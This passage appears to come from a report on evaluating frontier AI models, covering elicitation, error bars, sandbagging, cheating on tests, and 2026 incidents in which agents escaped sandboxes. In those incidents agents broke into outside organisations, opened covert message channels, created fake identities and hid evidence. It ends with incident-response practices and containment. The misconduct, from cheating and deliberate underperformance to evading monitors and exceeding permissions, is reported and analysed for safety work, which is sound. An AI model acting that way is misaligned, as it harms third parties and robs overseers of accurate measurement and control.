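Comparability conflicts with another common aim, measuring the most a model can do. Suppose one of the payroll company's two models works best when the prompt asks for a list of suspects first, and the other does better with a plain question. If both receive the same prompt, one is at a disadvantage. If each gets its own prompt, part of the difference between their scores may come from the evaluator's skill at writing prompts. The Network's answer is to grade all models the same way, but to choose how closely their prompts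 and settings should match based on the evaluation's purpose.

If the company plans to put the winning model into its existing software without changing the prompts, the evaluator should use those prompts for both models. If the company's programmers expect to spend a day adapting the prompts, the evaluator should spend a day adapting them for each model, with the same computing budget. The security agency wants to know the most an attacker could get out of either model, so it needs the best prompt for each, even if that makes the comparison less neat.

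Organisations that track progress over time usually put comparability first. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, gives every model the same set-up in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text they read and write) on its set of hacking tasks. It acknowledges that the limit lowers their success rate, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, but without the limit the models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a trend. Those results are useful for comparing one model with the next, but would be a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

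Changing the set-up also makes scores harder to compare over time. The research organisation Epoch AI notes in its *SWE-bench Verified* that in February 2026 it greatly improved its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. A higher score after that date may reflect the new scaffold rather than a better model.

Evaluators should choose the number of attempts with the same care. If a model has a 30% chance of finding a particular fault each time it tries, its chance of finding it at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The payroll company will run the model once, so the 30% figure applies. An attacker who can easily check each answer can try repeatedly, so 83% is a closer estimate of the chance that they find the fault.

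### Elicitation

The simplest way to elicit better performance is to rewrite the prompt, by hand or with another language model. Evaluators can also let the model reason for longer, give it better tools or a better scaffold, and allow more attempts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's list includes fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task. The Network asks evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them.

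These adjustments can make a large difference. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power for training. More recently, it measured the effect of letting models work for longer. On two sets of software tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the token limit was raised from one million to ten million, The Decoder reports. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the gain was about 22%. Models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only with more than ten million tokens.

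A tight token limit distorts results most on long tasks. UK AISI has a simulated computer network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into. None of the models it tested succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, 12 times the limit it uses for its comparisons. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million might have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

Elicitation can also make a score too high. In the payroll example, the evaluator may notice that many of the faults involve dates and tell the model to check dates carefully. The score rises, but the prompt now suits these programs and may not help with the company's own code. To detect this overfitting, evaluators have to tune the set-up on one group of items and measure the result on another. The Network calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

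The Network suggests splitting the items into three groups: a few for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. The payroll evaluator could use 4 programs for first experiments and 146 for tuning, and leave the last 50 unopened until the end. If the model finds 75% of the faults in the tuning programs but only 60% in the final ones, the evaluator should report 60% and suspect overfitting. The suggested split is only a rule of thumb. With thousands of items, a much smaller share would be enough for tuning.

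The Network does not say when to stop. For some kinds of failure, METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI agents, suggests a rough minimum of dealing with the five most important types found during tuning. Evaluators can also plot the score against the effort spent. If the score has levelled off after several serious attempts with different methods, more work will probably add little. Suppose instead that the model finds 60% of the faults with one million tokens, 66% with two million and 71% with four million. The score is still rising, so the evaluator can say that the model finds at least 71%, but not that 71% is its limit.

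For tests of dangerous abilities, the right amount of effort also depends on the attacker, so under Practice 4.1 of the misuse guideline, evaluators should account for any gap between their own effort and an attacker's. An evaluator may have two weeks with a model, while a criminal group could have a year and might fine-tune the model if its weights are public. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that organisations may be unable to simulate an attacker's time, equipment and expertise accurately.

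There is no formula for this correction, but evaluators can extend the curve of score against effort to the attacker's likely budget. An ability that appears suddenly, as in UK AISI's simulated network, would not show up on the curve beforehand. Evaluators can also make the task easier. The institute suggests this for red teams that have fewer resources than a real attacker, and it should work for capability tests as well. If the payroll evaluator tells the model which part of the program contains the fault and the model still can't find it, the failure is much better evidence of a real limit.

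An evaluation may also overstate what most users can achieve, because a developer's own staff can test a model without safeguards and fine-tune it with expert help, which customers of an online service may be unable to do. The result is still the right one to look at if the developer plans to publish the weights or fears that someone will steal them.

Testing before release cannot cover methods invented later, so UK AISI lists new agent frameworks and new elicitation techniques among its reasons for testing a model again after release.

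### Running, debugging and reporting

The Network recommends starting with a small run to confirm that the software works and the results look plausible. Established testing programs such as Inspect and Moonshot can send the prompts, handle errors and keep records. The evaluator should record the exact model version and the company that hosts it, because hosts may run the same model with less numerical precision or allow it less text at a time. If the first results are far below the developer's published scores, a faulty installation is a likely cause.

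A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so each item needs several attempts. Running every item the same number of times can waste money. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop, which stops testing where the results are already precise or stable enough.

Evaluators then need to read some of the transcripts, especially the failures. The payroll model may have named the right line in a format the grader did not recognise, or refused because the code looked like an attack. Transcripts can also reveal that a model has cheated or recognised the test. Zhu and colleagues also advise looking for odd patterns in the results. An easy item that every model fails may be impossible. Models that succeed only on the hard items may have found a shortcut.

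Some problems appear only in the final run, when evaluators may be tempted to keep adjusting until the score improves. METR distinguishes spurious failures, such as those caused by a broken tool, from real failures, which reflect the model's own limits. Evaluators may correct a spurious failure at this stage by repairing the cause and running the item again, or by counting the attempt as a success. They should address real failures only during tuning, before the final run. Whether a failure is spurious is sometimes a matter of opinion, so the evaluation report should list every correction.

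In the payroll example, the final 50 programs include 38 with a fault and 12 without. Suppose the first model finds 27 of the faults and raises 3 false alarms, while the second finds 24 and raises 1. The report should give both numbers for each model, the programmers' results on similar programs, and the margin of error, which will be wide with so few programs. It should also describe the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts and the tuning each model received, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. With a gap of only three faults, the evaluator can't confidently say that the first model is better at finding them. The company may reasonably choose the second if its programmers have little patience for false alarms.

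The evaluator should also disclose any known weaknesses in the test. Zhu and colleagues found that eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed were published without any acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation. The Network advises evaluators to keep the complete logs as well as the summary figures. If someone later finds unintended faults in five of the payroll programs, the evaluator can remove those programs and recalculate the scores without running the models again.

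## How certain is a score?

A model may answer the same question differently next time, and an evaluator could have picked other questions, so every score is an estimate with two sources of error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

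A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil has learned this week's 20 spelling words needs the first kind of accuracy. If the teacher wants to know how well the pupil spells in general, the 20 words are only a sample, and a different 20 might have given a different mark.

The error estimate for a score depends on whether the questions are a fixed set or a sample from a wider population. With a fixed set, the only uncertainty comes from the model varying between runs, and the evaluator can make it as small as they like with enough repeats. If the questions are a sample, the score also depends on which ones were drawn, and repeating the same questions does not reduce that uncertainty.

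### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 questions and runs each one 10 times. Each question has a true solve rate, which is the model's chance of getting it right on any one run. The mean solve rate is 0.70 and the standard deviation between questions is 0.35, so the model almost always solves some questions and almost never solves others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for both margins of error.

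The first step is to find how much the model's answers to the same question vary, on average. If a question's solve rate is p, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p), or p − p². The mean of p is 0.70, and the mean of p² is 0.70² + 0.35² = 0.6125. The average variance within a question is therefore 0.70 − 0.6125 = 0.0875.

For the fixed set, the evaluator divides this by the 2,000 answers, which gives 0.00004375. The square root of that is the standard error, 0.0066. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 1.3 percentage points, so it runs from 68.7% to 71.3%.

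For the population of questions, the evaluator also has to include the variance between questions, which is 0.35² = 0.1225. Ten runs reduce the variance within each question to 0.0875 ÷ 10 = 0.00875. The sum is 0.13125, and dividing it by the 200 questions gives 0.00065625. The standard error is now the square root of that, 0.0256, and the margin is about 5.0 points, so the interval runs from 65% to 75%.

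The same formulas show how the evaluator could best spend a larger or smaller budget.

| Questions | Runs per question | Margin for the fixed set (points) | Margin for the population (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Going from 10 runs per question to 100 takes ten times as much compute and barely changes the margin of error for the population of questions. Using the original 2,000 runs on 2,000 different questions cuts that margin from 5.0 points to 2.0.

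An evaluator can easily miscalculate the margin of error by treating the 2,000 answers to 200 questions as answers to 2,000 separate questions. This gives a margin of 2.0 points, which is too wide for the fixed set of questions and much too narrow for the population of questions. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way.

Even the wider interval is too narrow if the questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages.

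Benchmark developers also rarely draw their questions at random from a defined population, so "similar questions" is only loosely defined. Both intervals measure only chance error. They don't account for a badly chosen benchmark, faulty questions or a dispute over how to count cheating, which can easily cause larger errors.

### What NIST's statistical model adds

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). They compared ordinary averages with generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are common in other sciences but which few AI evaluators use.

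A basic GLMM for test results has three lines:

y_mqr ~ Bernoulli(p_mq)

log(p_mq / (1 − p_mq)) = θ_m − b_q

b_q ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The subscript m is the language model, q is the question and r is the run. The result y_mqr is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p_mq is the model's chance of getting that question right. "Bernoulli" means that each run gives a 1 with probability p_mq and a 0 otherwise. The left side of the second line is the logarithm of the odds of success, θ_m is the model's ability and b_q is the question's difficulty. The third line means that difficulties follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ.

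If a model has an ability of 1, it has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (b = 0) and a 27% chance of correctly answering a hard one (b = 2). To estimate its generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages these chances over the whole bell curve. Evaluators can add more terms. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of how mathematical skill carries over between languages, adds one for each pairing of model and language, because a model may be unusually weak in, say, Swahili.

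According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, all the methods produced similar accuracy figures on GPQA-Diamond but different intervals. For generalized accuracy, simple averages gave the widest intervals, averages over repeated runs gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method gave unnecessarily wide intervals. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions. A developer could then truthfully claim that its model scored better on GPQA-Diamond, but not that it is better at science questions of that kind.

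The GLMM's extra precision comes partly from extra assumptions, such as that question difficulty follows a bell curve. If a benchmark instead consists of very easy questions and nearly impossible ones, the interval could be misleadingly narrow. NIST reports the gain in precision for GLMMs whose assumptions suit the data, and adds that GLMMs give evaluators some ways to check those assumptions.

GLMMs also show patterns that are missing from an average score. The 22 models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but they were more likely to change their answer to the same argument question from run to run. The estimated difficulties also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the models,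 and that the difficulty labels GPQA-Diamond's writers had given their questions did little to predict which ones the models would miss.

More questions from the same benchmark may not settle which model is best, because some models are better suited to certain benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzes 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks, separating a model's general strength from its fit with particular benchmarks and scaffolds. Either kind of fit can change a ranking even if the models' average strengths stay the same.

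### How large a test has to be

Before comparing two models, an evaluator can calculate the comparison's statistical power, the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Miller's example assumes that the models find broadly the same questions hard and that their scores have no run-to-run noise. Under those assumptions, the evaluator needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 198 questions and realistic noise, the smallest difference the evaluator could reliably detect is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten.

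These figures apply if the evaluator compares the two models question by question. Comparing only the two averages wastes information, because part of the variation comes from hard questions that both models fail.

The payroll evaluator in the previous section had 38 faulty programs in the final test. Under Miller's assumptions about noise, running each model once per program could reliably detect only a gap of about 30 points or more. The two models were 8 points apart, so the test had little chance of showing which was better.

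Low power is also a problem when a developer has promised to act at a certain score. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) imagine a threshold of 25% on a test of a worrying ability and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% dangerous. They recommend basing the decision on the probability that the true rate is above the threshold. Their software, developed at UK AISI, fits layered versions of the GLMM in which results on one group of tasks inform the estimates for related groups. They designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, which are common when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

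### When a model never succeeds

A score of zero on a test of a dangerous ability is reassuring but easy to misread. Suppose an agent tries to break into a test network in 30 independent runs and fails every time. The usual formula for the standard error of a right-or-wrong score is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed score and n is the number of runs. When s = 0, the formula gives a standard error of 0, even though 30 failures don't prove that the agent can't succeed.

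A better method is to ask how high the true success rate could be without making 30 failures in a row very surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), which is about 0.095. The 95% upper bound is therefore 9.5%. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the kind used in the worked example, would be 11.6%.)

After 30 runs without a success, the evaluator can fairly claim that the agent succeeds in fewer than about one in ten attempts in this set-up, but not that it lacks the ability. If the true rate were 9.5%, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success. The true rate may well be much lower, or zero, but 30 runs are too few to establish that. Bringing the upper bound below 1% takes 299 runs without a success, which would cost about $60,000 at $200 a run. Bringing it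 below 0.1% takes 2,995 such runs, which would cost about $600,000.

These numbers hold only if the runs are independent and the set-up is fair. If a broken tool caused all 30 failures, the evaluator has learned almost nothing about the model. Thirty runs of one task also give little evidence about other tasks. Running 30 different tasks once each would bound the average success rate across similar tasks, if the 30 were a fair sample, but the model might still be good at a few of them.

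Evaluators can learn more from a limited budget by recording how far the agent got in each attempt. An agent that never finds a way into the network is probably further from success than one that gets in every time and fails at the last step, though both score zero. Layered models like those of Luettgau and colleagues can also draw on results from related tasks, but the conclusion then depends on how closely the tasks are related, which the evaluator has to justify. If elicitation was weak, no statistical method can make up for it.

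### What average accuracy hides

In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University bases its request for a reliability objective on a study of 14 models. The published version of that study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and corrects a mistake in how an earlier version calculated consistency.

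The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on jobs such as web research, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. They borrowed four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them in 12 ways. The table gives the main measures.

| Aspect | What the researchers did | Main measure (1 is best) |
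|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time | Accuracy after each change divided by accuracy before it, up to a limit of 1 |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
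| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules, such as a wrong refund | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times their average severity |

Two agents can both succeed in 60% of runs but differ widely in outcome consistency. If one always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others, its consistency is 1. If the other succeeds in three out of five runs on every task, its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but this wouldn't work with the second, because it fails some runs of every task.

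Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low in all the models. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed.

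These results come from two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The consistency measure also gives a perfect 1 to an agent that fails every task every time, so an agent that is starting to learn a task will look less consistent than one that can't do it at all. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Consistency is useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy, but an agent's score can fall because it is improving.

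### When one success is enough

How much reliability matters depends on who is harmed when an agent fails. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 99.8% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to succeed on nearly every attempt.

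Many attackers need only one success, because they can check each attempt and keep trying. Low consistency therefore doesn't protect against them, and the average score understates the danger. The Princeton researchers note that CAISI's draft of 800-2 allows for this by stating that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on a model's best or worst behaviour.

An unreliable model is less useful to an attacker who can't check its results or can't risk failing. A novice following a model's laboratory instructions may not notice a wrong step until the materials are ruined, and an intruder's first failed attempt may set off an alarm. Long tasks are also hard for an unreliable agent. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. For misuse of this kind, an evaluator should measure how often the model succeeds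 within the number of attempts the attacker could realistically make.

A single accidental failure may cause serious harm. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare but severe failures. Such failures are hard to rule out by testing, for the same reason that a dangerous ability is. If an agent went through all 130 runs of the 26 airline tasks without a severe violation, and the runs were independent, the upper bound on its violation rate would still be 2.3%. At that rate, an airline that handles 10,000 requests a day could have up to 230 severe violations daily.

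## What if the model recognises the test, cheats, or acts outside it?

If a model fails a dangerous task 299 times in a row, an evaluator can put its success rate below 1%, but only if the model was trying to succeed. Evaluators also assume that the model succeeds without cheating and that its actions stay inside the test, but by 2026 they had reason to doubt all three assumptions.

### Recognising the test

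Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It distorts a result only if it changes how the model behaves. In a propensity evaluation, the model may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In a capability evaluation, it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can do this without a human-like motive, either because training happened to favour low scores on certain kinds of question or because a developer with something to gain trained it to fail.

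Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, undermines the low scores that developers rely on when they argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For example, a model might be able to do half the tasks in an evaluation but deliberately fail any it recognises as a test. If it recognises a random fifth of the tasks, its score falls from 50% to 40%, which would rarely change a decision. If it recognises every task about weapons, because few real users ask about them, it scores zero on those tasks. Repeating the tasks doesn't help, because the model fails them for the same reason each time.

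A model's awareness of being tested can grow during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published measurements from an experimental OpenAI training run. The share of tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found that models took fewer covert actions, such as withholding information from a user, when they believed they were being tested. The model may have been aware in more than 20.6% of tests, since it may not always have put its awareness into words, but some of its remarks may not have affected what it did next.

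METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed "substantial situational awareness", including reasoning about the test environment. Agents with tools can also investigate their surroundings. In April 2026 UK AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

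Evaluators can respond by removing clues and making tasks more like real work, though the OpenClaw result suggests this is hard when an agent can explore its environment. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test. This works only while the model writes down what it is doing, and careless training can make it stop. A model penalised for mentioning tests may stop mentioning them but still notice them. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against the written reasoning.

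OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 also advise developers to hide this reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set "blocking thresholds", presumably levels at which work must stop. That seems useful, but it also gives developers a reason to lower the measured rate, which would fall just as much if models stopped mentioning that they recognised tests as if they stopped recognising them.

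UK AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an "auditing game", in which one team trained some models to hide an ability and another team tried to identify those models. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Further training on correct answers recovered the hidden ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score after training doesn't prove sandbagging. This matters less for safety decisions, because the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its first score.

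### Cheating and the time horizon

METR compares AI agents by their 50% time horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the agent can keep running. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes and then fail the next one.

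To estimate the horizon, METR runs the agent on software tasks of known length and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

odds of success = (h / t)^k

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, or a 50% chance. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 2-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour one. A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so its horizon depends heavily on the few long ones, and wrongly scoring a handful of those results can change it a lot.

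METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Sol's estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted its cheating attempts.

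| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

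Every way of scoring a run in which the model cheats has a drawback. Counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and would also overstate the ability of a model that cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it. The only real remedy is to fix the task and run it again, though a capable model may then find another flaw. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might help.

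Evaluators should also report the cheating itself, because finding and exploiting a bug in a test takes some of the same skill as hacking, and a customer would want to know that a model takes forbidden shortcuts. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem isn't limited to METR's tasks.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence is weaker than a measurement would have been, because the scores came from Sol's developer and a trend is least useful for identifying a model that departs from it.

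### Tests that did harm

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that the agents had been leaving each other messages in an internal database, and that when researchers closed that channel, the agents found another. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored, which makes the incident an extreme case of the cheating METR had seen in Sol.

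Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A false belief about being in a test can therefore be as dangerous as a correct one, because an agent with permission to attack everything in a simulation has no reason to hold back when its targets are actually real.

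Government testers at UK AISI also saw agents take sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Eastern Eye reports that Anthropic's Mythos created fake identities to win approval for its actions and then tried to hide the evidence, and that researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party, according to the TechRadar article. Its author helped found a security company, Mitiga, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the examples of slow detection are striking. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody noticed for 72 days. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in a statement from the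 centre that detecting incidents after the fact "will not be enough".

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then let projects resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

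On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without any live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company isolates these models in several layers and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape that isolation.

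OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident to test the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay is a fairly easy test, since the designers already knew what had gone wrong. The September incident is better evidence because it was new. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

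### The ten incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The table draws on The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

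| Stage | Practices | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Give agents only the access they need; hold drills; assess the risk before starting |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Define each agent's boundaries; watch its reasoning and actions; keep it away from the logs |
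| Respond | 5. Preserving and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Keep logs and model weights; stop the agent automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Rebuild from trusted versions; check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Working with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised; share near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA |

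The agencies use the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event that comes close to this is a near-miss. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. For example, an agent causes a control incident if it is told to attack a practice server and also attacks a hospital's server. If it attacked the hospital because an outsider had planted instructions on a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the definition excludes it even though the damage is the same.

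The TechRadar article criticises this exclusion and argues that the agencies wrote for laboratories and neglected the victims. The charge of neglect is only partly fair, because practice 8 calls for notifying third parties and giving them timelines and transcripts. Still, the agencies offer little help to a company that finds someone else's test agent in its systems. The exclusion makes sense for studying why agents exceed their instructions, but an operator would be unwise to prepare only for incidents that fit the definition.

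Two of the recommendations affect the value of test results. The first is that operators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so evaluators can no longer treat a faulty test environment as merely a source of wrong scores. The second is that, after an incident in training, developers should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. If a developer trained a model only until the alerts stopped, the model could learn to evade the monitors.

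The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run or evaluation starts, and want outside auditors to check the controls. The practices are voluntary, but The National Law Review expects them to become a standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably. NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incident response. It may add a separate part on harm from misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the British government has promised its own procedures for incidents with AI agents.

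### Risk before release

On 12 October 2026, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, UK AISI argued that risk now arises during development, before a model reaches the public. Daws's article about it, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026), describes guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their models. The incidents of 2026 support the institute's argument, since the harm came from the tests and involved no customers. Developers also use new models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They warn that rules designed for public release may miss the risks of that period.

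Earlier guidance partly covered development. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse guideline covers measurement during training, and *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists a model's expected capability and the developer's plans for monitoring it among the things to share. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, many companies' safety frameworks include evaluations during training and conditions for halting development. But those conditions apply when worrying capabilities emerge, and a developer learns that by testing, so it has to decide how tightly to contain a model before it knows what the model can do.

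A cautious developer could test a model in steps, starting with written questions and no tools, then moving to an isolated network, and adding access only after the monitors have worked at the previous step. Results from older models would help the developer choose the first level of containment. OpenAI has adopted a broadly similar approach, with one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. The test before release is then the last of several checks, and a bad result at an earlier check can stop the work.

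Tighter containment, however, makes the test less realistic. If the sandbox has no internet access, the model may recognise the test more easily, and the evaluator learns less about how it would behave with a real browser. Elicitation is still a reason for tighter containment, because it can give the model better tools and remove its safeguards, which makes an escape more dangerous.

Even a well-contained test before release will miss some risks. METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating and concealment were easy to see, because OpenAI would probably also notice worse behaviour. METR could worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to evade detection. METR considers it impossible to check whether a model has done so in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because an outside tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

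## How does a test result become an estimate of risk?

A model's test score is not an estimate of risk, even if the model performs as well as it can, doesn't cheat and stays inside the test. In Objective 1 of its misuse guideline, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to start estimating risk before they train a model. At that stage, they forecast what the model will be able to do, describe how people might misuse it, and estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm. Later tests can confirm or correct those estimates.

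### Threat profiles and marginal risk

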